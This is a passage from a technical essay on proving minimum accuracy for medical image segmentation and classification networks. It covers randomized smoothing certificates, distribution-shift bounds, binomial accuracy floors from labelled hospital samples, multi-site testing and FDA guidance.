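Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) = 1.96$. No change shorter than $R$ can alter the majority answer. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as diseased. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.989, which gives a radius $R$ of about 1.15.

To prove the formula for two possible answers, consider every network that gives the winning answer with probability $p$ around the scan, and find the one that a change $\delta$ harms most. That network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Only the noise along the direction of $\delta$ then matters, and the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the scan. Moving the scan towards the boundary by the length of $\delta$ reduces the probability to

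$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half until the scan reaches the boundary. The proof holds for networks of any design or size. The vote alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any change larger than the radius, Cohen and colleagues can construct a network with the same vote whose majority answer changes.

A smoothed ResNet-50 was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs. At a radius of 0.5, it was both correct and provably stable on 49% of them, and its ordinary accuracy at the same noise level was 67%. At a radius of 3, which needed more noise, the figures were 12% and 44%. The network also has to be trained on noisy images, because otherwise it may misclassify the noisy copies that determine the smoothed prediction.

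The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8$\sigma$. Certifying one photograph with that many copies took 110 seconds. If a 3D network needed a tenth of a second per copy, certifying one patch of the running example would take almost three hours.

### A separate vote for every voxel

A network that outlines a structure can use the same noisy copies of the image for all voxels and take a separate vote for each voxel. Votes near the edge of the structure are often almost evenly split. The certified radius for the whole outline could be no larger than the radius for its least certain voxel, which might be close to zero.

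SegCertify (Fischer et al., 2021) leaves uncertain voxels unlabelled. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, and the method labels a voxel only if it can show that the label's probability exceeds $\tau$. All labelled voxels then share the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.67$\sigma$ when $\tau = 0.75$.

The confidence level needs correcting because each voxel is a separate statistical test. With a 0.1% chance of error per voxel, a patch of 2,097,152 voxels could contain about 2,100 false certificates. The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false certificate to 0.1%. It tests the voxels in order, from strongest evidence to weakest, allowing each an error chance of 0.1% divided by the number of voxels still untested, and stops at the first failure.

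With 100 noisy copies and $\tau = 0.75$, a single voxel tested alone would need 89 matching votes. Correcting for two million tests raises this to 98 for the first voxel of the patch, and the requirement drops to 96 once 99% of the voxels have passed. The correction leaves more edge voxels undecided, but 100 copies are still enough to certify the clear-cut voxels, and they take ten seconds at a tenth of a second each.

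Some undecided voxels can still receive a less specific label. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) group related classes, so that a pixel whose votes are split between "car" and "truck" can be certified as "vehicle". Similarly, a voxel whose votes are split between the solid part of a brain tumour and the surrounding swelling could be certified as "abnormal tissue". This would leave fewer voxels undecided, but it would not help a surgeon who needs the boundary between the solid tumour and the swelling. Anani and colleagues tested the method on photographs, including street scenes.

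### Certified Dice on X-rays, skin and colon images

In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to five collections of two-dimensional medical images. Three contained chest X-rays (JSRT, Montgomery and Shenzhen), one skin lesions, and one colonoscopy images. They tested the segmentation networks U-Net, ResUNet++ and DeepLabV2.

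They placed a denoiser in front of these networks instead of training them on noisy images. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images, trained on ordinary photographs. Each noisy copy passed through it once before segmentation. They used 100 copies per image and a threshold of 0.75.

The table shows the Dice scores for ResUNet++ on JSRT, which has 247 images, about a fifth of them used for testing. The first row shows the scores for the ordinary network without noise.

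| Noise, $\sigma$ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

Large organs kept most of their score at a radius of 0.67, but the clavicles, the smallest structures tested, did not. Laousy and colleagues suggest that the noise and the denoising step remove fine detail. Because most lesions are also small, the clavicle result may be more relevant to a hospital looking for tumours. The skin lesions did better, scoring 0.77 at the same radius, but they often fill a large part of the photograph.

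The choice of network also made a large difference. On the Shenzhen X-rays at a radius of 0.67, the lung score was 0.89 for U-Net and 0.90 for ResUNet++, but only 0.04 for DeepLabV2. Without the denoiser, SegCertify scored 0.07 for the JSRT lungs at the same radius. That comparison somewhat favours the denoiser, because the network used with SegCertify was trained with a noise level of 0.25 rather than 1.

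Certified Dice ignores undecided pixels, so the ordinary Dice score can fall below it. In the previous section's example, with 1,000 voxels in each outline, the verifier could not decide 100 correct voxels and 300 background ones. Leaving those 400 out of the calculation gives a score of 2 × 700/(900 + 900) = 0.78, but the guaranteed score is 0.64.

Network size is not the main obstacle. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) combined a denoiser with 552 million weights and a segmentation network with 568 million, applying the denoiser first. On 100 street scenes, this combination correctly certified 77% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and 47% at 0.67. It left nearly all the other pixels undecided, so its certificates were almost always correct. Volumes would need a denoiser that works in three dimensions or slice by slice. Laousy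 and colleagues named 3D images as future work.

### The radius and a small change in brightness

Suppose a new scanner makes every voxel of the running patch brighter by 0.05, which is a twentieth of the full scale. The length of this change is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 72$$

or 108 times the largest radius in the table. Spread evenly over the patch, a change of length 0.67 would alter each voxel by only 0.00046. If the brightness scale covers 2,000 Hounsfield units, that is less than one unit.

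A radius from X-rays may understate the radius possible for a volume. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If a network first averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels, the noise in each average is half as large. A developer can therefore double $\sigma$ when the image has twice as many pixels along each side, and the radius doubles too. In three dimensions, averaging 2 × 2 × 2 blocks reduces the noise by a factor of 2.8, so the radius can grow by the same factor.

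But the length of the brightness change grows just as fast. In a 512 × 512 X-ray, brightening every pixel by 0.05 is a change of length 25.6, 38 times the radius of 0.67. The running patch has eight times as many voxels, so the radius could grow to 1.9, but the length of the brightness change would grow to 72, still 38 times the radius. Higher resolution therefore allows a larger radius but doesn't help it cover a change to the whole image.

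A more basic difficulty is that some changes that should alter the network's answer are much shorter than 72. Erasing a liver lesion of 1,000 voxels that is 50 Hounsfield units darker than the surrounding tissue changes each of those voxels by 0.025, so the change has length 0.79. Brightening the whole patch by 1.1 Hounsfield units produces a change of the same length. If a network correctly distinguishes the scans with and without the lesion, its certified radii for the two scans cannot add up to more than 0.79. Even for a lung nodule of the same size, about 800 Hounsfield units denser than the surrounding lung, the limit is only 12.6.

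This limit applies to any method that certifies all changes within a given Euclidean length, whatever the noise level. A radius large enough to include a change of length 72 would also include scans from which the disease had disappeared.

The noise also removes information needed to detect lesions. At $\sigma = 1$, the level needed for a radius of 0.67 in the table, even an ideal detector that knew the liver lesion's exact position and shape would distinguish the two scans only 65% of the time. Laousy and colleagues mention several impossibility results for smoothing that also rest on this loss of information, and they expect a denoiser to reduce the problem by reconstructing what the noise removed. A denoiser can restore typical anatomy, but it cannot determine whether this patient had a faint lesion if the noisy image no longer shows it.

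Certificates look even weaker when every voxel may change by up to $\eta$. Such a change can be as long as $\eta\sqrt d$ for $d$ voxels, so a radius of $R$ covers only

$$\eta = \frac{R}{\sqrt d}$$

At a fixed radius, the permitted change per voxel therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of voxels. For the running patch and a radius of 0.67, it is about an eighth of a grey level out of 255, whereas the video test of deterministic verification allowed changes of up to three levels.

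*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes some variants of randomised smoothing that add noise in a lower-dimensional space, and others that certify regions extending further in some directions than in others. Both could help if developers knew which differences between scanners to expect. The brightness change in the example, for instance, can be described completely by a single number, even though it is very large when measured across two million voxels.

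### A floor for every domain within a Wasserstein distance

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, extended smoothing from single images to distributions. Let $s(x,y)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a diagnosis is correct or how well an outline overlaps the reference, and let $\bar s$ be its average over the added noise. For every target domain $T$ whose Wasserstein distance from the source domain $S$ is at most $\varepsilon$,

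$$\mathbb{E}_T[\bar s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_S[\bar s] - \psi(\varepsilon), \qquad \psi(\varepsilon) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

This has the form of the statement the hospital wants, with $Q$ as the set of all domains within distance $\varepsilon$. One labelled test at the source gives a lower bound on accuracy for all of them. Suppose a held-out test with $\sigma = 1$ and one noisy copy per patient shows that source accuracy is at least 0.85. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\psi$ is 0.04, so accuracy is at least 0.81 at every hospital in the set.

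The proof pairs source cases with target cases so that the average distance between paired scans is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding random noise to a scan gives a distribution of inputs. If two paired scans are close, their distributions largely overlap, so the network's average scores on them must be similar. The function $\psi$ bounds the difference in scores for each pair and, because it is concave, also bounds the average difference over all pairs. Some scans may therefore change a lot if others change little.

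Earlier bounds for Wasserstein shifts did not add noise. Kumar and colleagues cite Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) as an example of work that relies on the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, the most its output can change per unit of change in the image. They note that this constant becomes extremely large in deep networks. With noise, the average score changes by at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit for any network.

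For volumes, the noise would have to be very large. If the target hospital's patches are all brighter by 0.05, the distance is 72, and keeping the loss of accuracy below 0.05 requires a $\sigma$ of about 577. No network could recognise a lesion through this noise, because its $\sigma$ is about 577 times the full range from black to white.

The hospital would also struggle to show that it lies within a useful distance. Suppose two samples of patches come from the same hospital, with independent noise of 20 Hounsfield units in every voxel. The noise alone puts any two patches about 20 units of length apart, so the estimated Wasserstein distance between the samples would be at least about 20, even though the true distance is zero. No realistic number of patches would bring this estimate below 0.67.

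### Adding noise to brightness instead of voxels

Kumar and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by describing the shift with a few parameters. Their theorem still holds if making one change after another has the same effect as making a single change with the parameters added together. They measure the distance between two images by the size of the parameters needed to turn one into the other, and add noise to the parameters instead of the pixels.

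Their experiments used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32-pixel colour images. For changes in the balance of red, green and blue, they showed the network one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled so that its brightest pixel was 1, and certified an accuracy of 87.1%. For changes in hue, they rotated the hue by a random angle and certified 87.9%. Both guarantees hold however large the change, because the altered and unaltered images produce the same distribution of inputs to the network. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples with 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

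A CT network could use the same trick for a constant change in brightness by subtracting each patch's average brightness before analysing the patch. The change of length 72 would then have no effect, and no noise would be needed. This suggests that removing simple scanner differences can be easier than certifying accuracy under them.

The method could also cover the MRI bias fields from the previous section. Writing the field as a multiplier

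$$\exp\!\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{20}\alpha_i\,\varphi_i(p)\Big)$$

lets two fields combine by adding their coefficients, as the theorem requires. If each coefficient again differs by at most 0.005, the distance between the domains is at most about 0.022. With noise of 0.1 in each coefficient, the possible loss of accuracy is 0.09, so a source accuracy of at least 0.85 would give a floor of 0.76. Deterministic verification of the same changes had to deal with millions of ReLUs, whereas this calculation needs one noisy copy of each test scan and takes no longer for a larger volume than the network itself does.

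However, if no permitted change of parameters turns one image into the other, the distance between them is infinite. The floor for bias fields therefore requires the target domain to match the source in everything except its bias fields. The certificate would not apply if the target domain had a different noise level, sharper images or older patients. A hospital might measure a brightness difference by scanning the same test object on both machines, but this would not show that everything else was the same.

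Labels cannot change either, because Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two cases with different labels to infinity. A finite distance between hospitals therefore requires every source case to have a target counterpart with the same label. This rules out differences in labelling practice or prevalence. If half the source patients are diseased but only one in twenty target patients is, some diseased source cases have no diseased counterpart. When the labels are outlines, the restriction is stronger, because the two hospitals must have the same distribution of outlines, and a hospital whose patients have slightly larger tumours is infinitely far from the source.

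### Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues (2022) base certificates on the Hellinger distance, which allows labels to change. It measures how much two distributions overlap. If $z$ stands for a scan together with its label,

$$H^2(S,T) = 1 - \int \sqrt{S(z)\,T(z)}\;dz$$

The distance is 0 for identical domains and 1 for domains with no cases in common. If it is at most $\rho$, a short calculation gives

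$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \sin^2\!\Big(\arcsin\sqrt{R_S(h)} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\Big)$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. Beyond that, the bound is 1. The reason is that sorting cases into right and wrong answers cannot increase the distance between two domains, so the two error rates can differ only by a limited amount. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including 1 − Dice, and for the original network without added noise. With a source error of 0.10 and a distance of 0.1, the target error is at most 0.20.

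The Hellinger distance is now finite for a change in prevalence. If the share of diseased patients falls from 50% to 5%, while diseased and healthy scans look the same as before, the distance is 0.39. The network with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a source accuracy of 0.80, from which the inequality guarantees only 0.27 at the target, although the true value is 0.71. The guarantee is this low because it must hold for every shift of the same size, including those that add cases the network gets wrong. The simpler argument from sensitivity and specificity gave a floor of 0.70 for this shift.

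The bound also covers changes in labelling. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans but label 20% of them differently. For a network with no errors at the source, the formula gives a target error of at most 0.36, while the true error is 0.20. The distance in this bound already includes the labelling disagreement, whereas the classical bound would need the unknown term $\lambda$ to account for it.

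For whole scans, though, the Hellinger distance is usually close to its maximum. In the earlier model with independent voxels, where the new scanner raises every voxel's average by 0.01 standard deviations, the overlap integral for the patch in the running example is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, so the bound is vacuous. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 would allow a rise of only 0.0002 standard deviations. As with the density ratio, correlations between voxels can make the distance smaller or larger, depending on the kind of change.

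The inequality gives a useful guarantee only if the two hospitals' scans are similar. If a classifier can tell the scans apart with 97% accuracy, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.81. With a source error of 0.10, the inequality then permits a target error of 99.9%. The distance reflects every detectable difference, including those that do not affect the diagnosis.

As with the proxy A-distance, unlabelled scans can show that the Hellinger distance is large but not that it is small. To bound the part of the distance that comes from differences in labelling, the hospital would need labelled scans from its own patients, which it could also use to measure the network's accuracy directly.

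## Testing on labelled scans from the target hospital

A hospital that labels a random sample of its own scans can prove a minimum accuracy without measuring any distance between domains. If it draws patients at random and an expert checks the network's answer for each one, each answer is right with probability $a$, the network's accuracy at that hospital, so the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. This is true for any number of weights or voxels and any domain shift, including a change in labelling practice.

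### Exact limits for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose the network is right about all 59 patients in the sample. If its accuracy were below 95%, the chance of this would be less than $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%. With 58 patients the bound would be 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence.

For $k$ errors on $n$ patients, the floor is the value of $a$ that solves

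$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-a)^i\,a^{\,n-i} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of $k$ errors or fewer. The solution is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit, which equals $\delta^{1/n}$ when there are no errors. The table shows the smallest samples that support three accuracy floors at 95% confidence.

| Errors observed | Patients for a floor of 90% | Patients for a floor of 95% | Patients for a floor of 99% |
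|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

Hoeffding's inequality would give a floor of only 84% for 59 right answers out of 59. For the earlier example of 540 right answers out of 600, the exact floor is 87.7%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 85%.

A hospital that observes an accuracy of 95% needs just over 100 patients to show that the true accuracy is at least 90%. A result of 95 out of 100 narrowly fails, but 98 out of 103 is enough, as is 114 out of 120. However, a network with a true accuracy of 95% will often score a little lower by chance, and it has only a 61% chance of making six errors or fewer on 120 patients. For an 80% chance of success, the hospital needs 179 patients, which allows 11 errors. In the test with 59 patients, even a network with 99% accuracy has only a 55% chance of passing without error.

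### A floor on the mean Dice score

Dice scores are not right-or-wrong answers, so the binomial formula does not apply to their mean. Hoeffding's inequality does, but it needs 600 patients for a margin of 0.05. Researchers usually rely on Student's t distribution instead, which gives the lower limit

$$\bar D - t_{n-1,\,1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean Dice score, $s$ is the standard deviation across patients, and $t$ is about 1.7 for samples of this size at 95% confidence. With a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 46 patients is enough to put the limit above 0.80.

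The t formula needs far fewer patients because it assumes that the variation in scores can be estimated from the sample. Suppose a network scores 0.90 on 97% of patients and 0 on the rest, so its true mean is 0.873. A sample of 46 patients has about a 25% chance of containing none of the failures. All the observed scores are then 0.90, and the formula returns a floor of 0.90, which is above the true mean. The chance of error is therefore about 25%, rather than the stated 5%.

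André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, used the results of 19 networks on each of 12 CT and MRI segmentation tasks to measure how common such problems are. They estimated the distribution of scores for each network and task, drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true mean. With ten patients, the t interval for mean Dice typically contained it 92.5% of the time, and larger samples brought this closer to 95%. The worst cases usually involved a few patients with extreme scores, as in the example. Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as t intervals. The t formula is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the mean, but it does not prove a lower bound.

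A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing an acceptable Dice score before the test and counting each patient as a pass or a fail. If all 59 patients score at least 0.7, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of the hospital's patients would too. The mean must then be at least 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. This bound is low, but the guarantee about the share of patients who pass is probably more useful to a clinician.

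A floor on the mean is not a floor for each patient, as the earlier example of a mean Dice of 0.8 showed. Even the pass-or-fail test allows one patient in twenty to fail, and no random sample of a large patient population can rule out failures altogether.

André and colleagues also compared segmentation with classification, using 19 networks on each of 12 classification tasks. In the median case, a two-sided 95% interval with a total width of 0.05 required about 250 patients for mean Dice and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. They attribute the difference to how much information each patient provides, since a diagnosis is either right or wrong while a Dice score combines many voxels. A quarter of the segmentation cases needed fewer than 50 patients. The exact binomial interval contained the true accuracy more often than its stated confidence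 requires, so the stated confidence still holds, though the interval is somewhat wider than necessary.

### Intervals missing from published papers

Published studies rarely include the confidence interval a hospital would need to judge a reported Dice score. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

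Christodoulou and colleagues could reconstruct the missing intervals for 77 of the papers. They fitted a curve that predicts the standard deviation of Dice from its mean, and checked it on results from 56 earlier competitions. They then applied the t formula to each paper's best method. The intervals had a median width of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. The median gap between the best and second-best methods was only 0.01, and in about 65% of the papers the second-best method's mean fell inside the best method's interval.

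If the reported Dice is 0.85 with an interval 0.31 wide, the true Dice could be anywhere from about 0.70 to nearly 1. Even a narrow interval applies only to patients like those in the test set, so another hospital would still have to run its own test.

### Conditions on the sample

The binomial floor holds only if every patient for whom the hospital intends to use the network has the same chance of being sampled. Suppose the hospital samples only scheduled patients, and emergency patients make up a fifth of the total. A floor of 95% for the scheduled patients then guarantees only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% overall, because the network could be wrong about every emergency patient. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, found that 98% were retrospective, meaning that they used existing records. A retrospective sample can still be random if the hospital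 draws it at random from a complete list of patients, including those with poor or incomplete scans.

The sample size must be the number of patients. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* reports its CT results per slice for an external group of 30. If those are 30 patients, even correct results for all of them would support a minimum accuracy of only 90.5%, no matter how many slices they supplied.

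The reference labels must also be reliable. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, the largest multi-site test described below, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) visually checked 1,201 brain-tumour outlines and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines and blood marked as tumour. If at most a share $\eta$ of a hospital's reference diagnoses are wrong, true accuracy is at least the measured floor minus $\eta$, so a floor of 95% becomes 85% if a tenth are wrong.

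The way experts produce the labels can also affect the test's results. Many of the hospitals in that test started from outlines drawn by existing networks, which their experts then corrected. This saves time, but if experts leave small mistakes uncorrected, the test may favour networks that make the same mistakes. A hospital could have experts outline at least some scans without seeing any network's output.

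The network must stay the same from the test onwards. If a developer keeps submitting new versions, each with an accuracy just below 95%, each has almost a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample of 59 patients. Over ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A hospital that expects several attempts should divide the 5% allowed chance of a false pass among them.

Finally, the method makes one assumption about domain shift, which is that none occurs at this hospital after the test. The sample comes from past patients while the guarantee concerns future ones, so the hospital's patient population, equipment and labelling practice must not change. A new scanner, scanning protocol or referral policy requires a new sample. Gradual changes are harder to notice, and the hospital may need to label a few scans regularly to detect them.

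### Rare diseases and subgroups

Overall accuracy can be high even when the network misses a rare disease, so a hospital may want a separate minimum for sensitivity. Guaranteeing a minimum of 95% requires testing the network on 59 patients with the disease, with no misses. To find that many, the hospital has to label scans from about 1,180 randomly chosen patients if one in twenty has the disease, or about 5,900 if one in a hundred does.

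Sampling diseased and healthy patients separately can greatly reduce this work. The hospital tests 59 of each and combines the two results using the known prevalence. But it has to identify the diseased patients without relying on the network, and its records contain only the cases that doctors diagnosed. If doctors tend to miss the same faint lesions as the network, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

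Subgroups such as children, or patients scanned on one machine, have the same problem. If a sample contains ten children and the network is right about all of them, the floor for children is only 74%. A hospital that wants a floor of 95% for each of ten subgroups, with 95% confidence that all ten floors hold, needs 104 patients in each subgroup and no errors among the 1,040 patients.

Approximate intervals are also less reliable when some classes are rare. In André and colleagues' simulations with 50 patients, a common resampling method for accuracy intervals failed seriously only on datasets with unequal class sizes. Intervals for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many patients to be as reliable as those for ordinary accuracy. This is another reason to use exact limits for small groups.

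### Measured differences between hospitals

Tests have found that accuracy varies widely between hospitals, which makes a valid accuracy floor at one hospital less useful elsewhere. AlBadawy and colleagues (2018), for example, trained small networks to outline brain tumours using patients from two institutions. According to *Brain Tumor Diagnosis Using Machine Learning*, mean Dice scores were 0.68 and 0.59 when each network was tested on the other institution's patients. *A Review on a Deep Learning Perspective in Brain Cancer Classification* gives the same scores and adds that networks trained and tested at the same institution did better.

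The two reviews give different patient totals, 44 and 68. If there were 44, half from each institution, the reported standard deviation of 0.19 gives an uncertainty of about ±0.08. The experiment is therefore too small to measure the loss precisely.

Scores do not always fall on scans from new hospitals. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* trained three networks on a public brain-tumour collection and scans from 12 hospitals, then tested them on 227 patients from elsewhere. The best network, an nnU-Net, had a median Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline, of 0.86 on the internal test and 0.93 on the external one. But its Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the predicted and reference boundaries lie at their worst point, rose from 10.1 to 13.9 millimetres. The mix of tumours may explain part of the difference between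 the tests, so the result does not show that moving to new hospitals improved the network's performance.

Zenk and colleagues evaluated 41 networks in the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, using 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The training set had 1,251 patients. The networks outlined three regions of each brain tumour, and each patient's score was the average Dice across the three.

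The hospitals ran the networks on their own computers, so those that could not share scans could still take part. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* describes the software they used. Running all 41 networks on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about two hours per network. Setting up the system at all the sites took several weeks, mainly because the organisers had to solve technical problems remotely.

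The top-ranked network had a median Dice above 0.9 at most institutions, but scores were clearly lower at several others. Scores varied much less among the best networks than among institutions, so a hospital would learn little about its own results by choosing the winner of a competition. The outlines for some patients were very poor, even at institutions that had supplied training data. In the scans the organisers could inspect, typical errors included marking unrelated disease as swelling around the tumour and missing small tumour spots away from the main mass.

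A later edition, FeTS 2024, evaluated six teams. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that the best method had mean Dice scores of 0.73 for the enhancing part of the tumour, 0.76 for its core and 0.75 for the whole tumour. Worse networks could explain the lower scores, but so could a change in the test patients or the rules. The scores are also averages, so they do not show how the method performed at its worst hospital.

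### Hospitals as the unit of sampling

To make a claim about untested hospitals, researchers have to treat each tested hospital as one observation. A successful test at one hospital is then one success with $n = 1$, for which the exact formula gives a floor of 0.05. The test therefore supports only the claim that at least 5% of hospitals would pass. Testing more patients at the same hospital makes that hospital's result more precise but does not raise the 5% floor.

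By the same calculation as before, to claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of hospitals would pass, a study must test 59 randomly chosen hospitals and find that all of them pass. If one fails, the study needs 93 hospitals to make the same claim. A study the size of FeTS could support a claim of at least 91% if all 32 institutions passed. If four failed, the lower bound would be just under 74%.

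These figures treat the result at each hospital as certain, but each hospital also tests only a sample of patients. Suppose a hospital passes if the network is right about all 59 of its sampled patients, and 59 hospitals out of 59 pass. Let $f$ be the share of all hospitals where true accuracy is at least 95%. At the other hospitals, the chance of passing is below 5%, so a random hospital passes with probability at most $f + 0.05(1-f)$. The results show with 95% confidence that this probability is at least 0.95. Hence

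$$f \ge \frac{0.95-0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.947$$

The uncertainty within each hospital therefore has very little effect. But the study requires the network to make no errors on 3,481 labelled patients, and a network with 99% accuracy at every hospital would almost certainly fail.

The hospitals must also be a random sample of those where the developer wants to sell the network. The FeTS institutions came from earlier competitions and an existing research collaboration, so they may have better equipment or more experienced radiologists than a typical hospital. The claim does not cover a new hospital from a group that had no chance of being selected.

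### Predicting the result at the next hospital

Other methods use the hospitals' actual scores instead of counting how many hospitals pass, which usually requires fewer hospitals but more assumptions. Users of these methods must choose how to combine hospitals of different sizes. Suppose a network is 95% accurate at one hospital with 900 patients and 80% accurate at nine hospitals with 100 patients each. Its accuracy is 87.5% over all patients but 81.5% when every hospital counts equally. The 81.5% figure is the better estimate for a randomly chosen hospital. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, a 2026 study of tabular hospital data, also weights hospitals equally.

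*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) warns about comparing error rates inside and outside the training hospitals. Its models could estimate an adjustment for each training hospital but had to predict without one at a new hospital, so the two error rates measure different tasks. The same would apply to an imaging network whose developer adjusts it for each training hospital.

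Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard method for combining clinical trials, can be used to predict the score at a new hospital. If $y_i$ is the measured score at hospital $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true score, the model is

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty due to the number of patients tested at hospital $i$, and $\tau$ is the spread between hospitals. Suppose ten hospitals have an average Dice of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each tested enough patients to make $\sigma_i$ negligible. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.827 for the average over all hospitals, but 0.773 for the next hospital. With three hospitals and the same average and standard deviation, the limit for the next hospital would be 0.715.

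When $\sigma_i$ is not negligible, the usual formula can be too optimistic. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) notes that its intervals often cover a new result less frequently than they should, especially with fewer than 20 studies. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) proposes a correction that worked well in simulations with as few as three studies. All these intervals assume that the true scores follow a normal distribution, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that they may not. If one hospital in ten uses a protocol on which the network fails, a random sample of ten hospitals will include no such hospital about 35% of the time, and the calculated limit will then be too high.

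Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, avoid the normal distribution. For $K$ randomly chosen hospitals with $n_k$ patients and a measured error of $\hat R_k$ each, they prove with confidence $1-\delta$ that the share of all hospitals with a true error of at least $\lambda$ is no more than

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\!\left[\hat R_k \ge \lambda - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{K+1}{\delta}}{2n_k}}\,\right] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{2(K+1)}{\delta}}{2K}}$$

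The sum counts hospitals whose error might reach $\lambda$ given the uncertainty from their patients, and the last term accounts for the limited number of hospitals. Suppose 59 hospitals each test the network on 600 patients and none measures an error above 5%. The bound then guarantees an accuracy above 87% at about 74% of hospitals. Reducing the last term to 0.05 would take about 2,300 hospitals. The exact binomial test needs only 59 because it uses one threshold chosen in advance and no hospital fails, whereas this bound covers every threshold at once.

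Najafi and colleagues also give bounds for new hospitals that come from a different population of hospitals. In one version, the types of hospital are the same but their proportions change, and the bound uses the least favourable proportions within a stated limit. In another, new types can appear. Both versions require knowing how far the two populations differ, so the earlier problem of measuring domain shift recurs between populations of hospitals. They tested the bounds on simulated users with ordinary two-dimensional images rather than on hospitals.

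Hierarchical conformal prediction may help a hospital that can label only a few scans. The original method uses data from several groups to build a prediction set for a case from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends it to use the first few labelled cases from the new group, which is meant to make the sets smaller. If the method is used to predict the network's Dice score, it could give a lower limit on the score for the next patient, based on data from other hospitals and a few local scans. The guarantee still requires the hospitals to be comparable draws from one population. It also averages over both hospitals and patients, so at a particular hospital the limit could fail more often than the stated rate.

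## What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators rely on tests that the manufacturer runs on labelled scans before sale, usually at hospitals other than the one that later buys the network. The results describe a group of hospitals, and a buyer has to judge how far those results apply to its own patients.

### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, a manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI tools that interpret scans. On the most common route, 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which need not use AI. A successful application shows that a network is comparable with an existing product, but it does not guarantee a minimum accuracy at every hospital.

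FDA described the evidence it would like to see in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Its recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA put the final version on the lower-priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The final version was still unpublished when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made it a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

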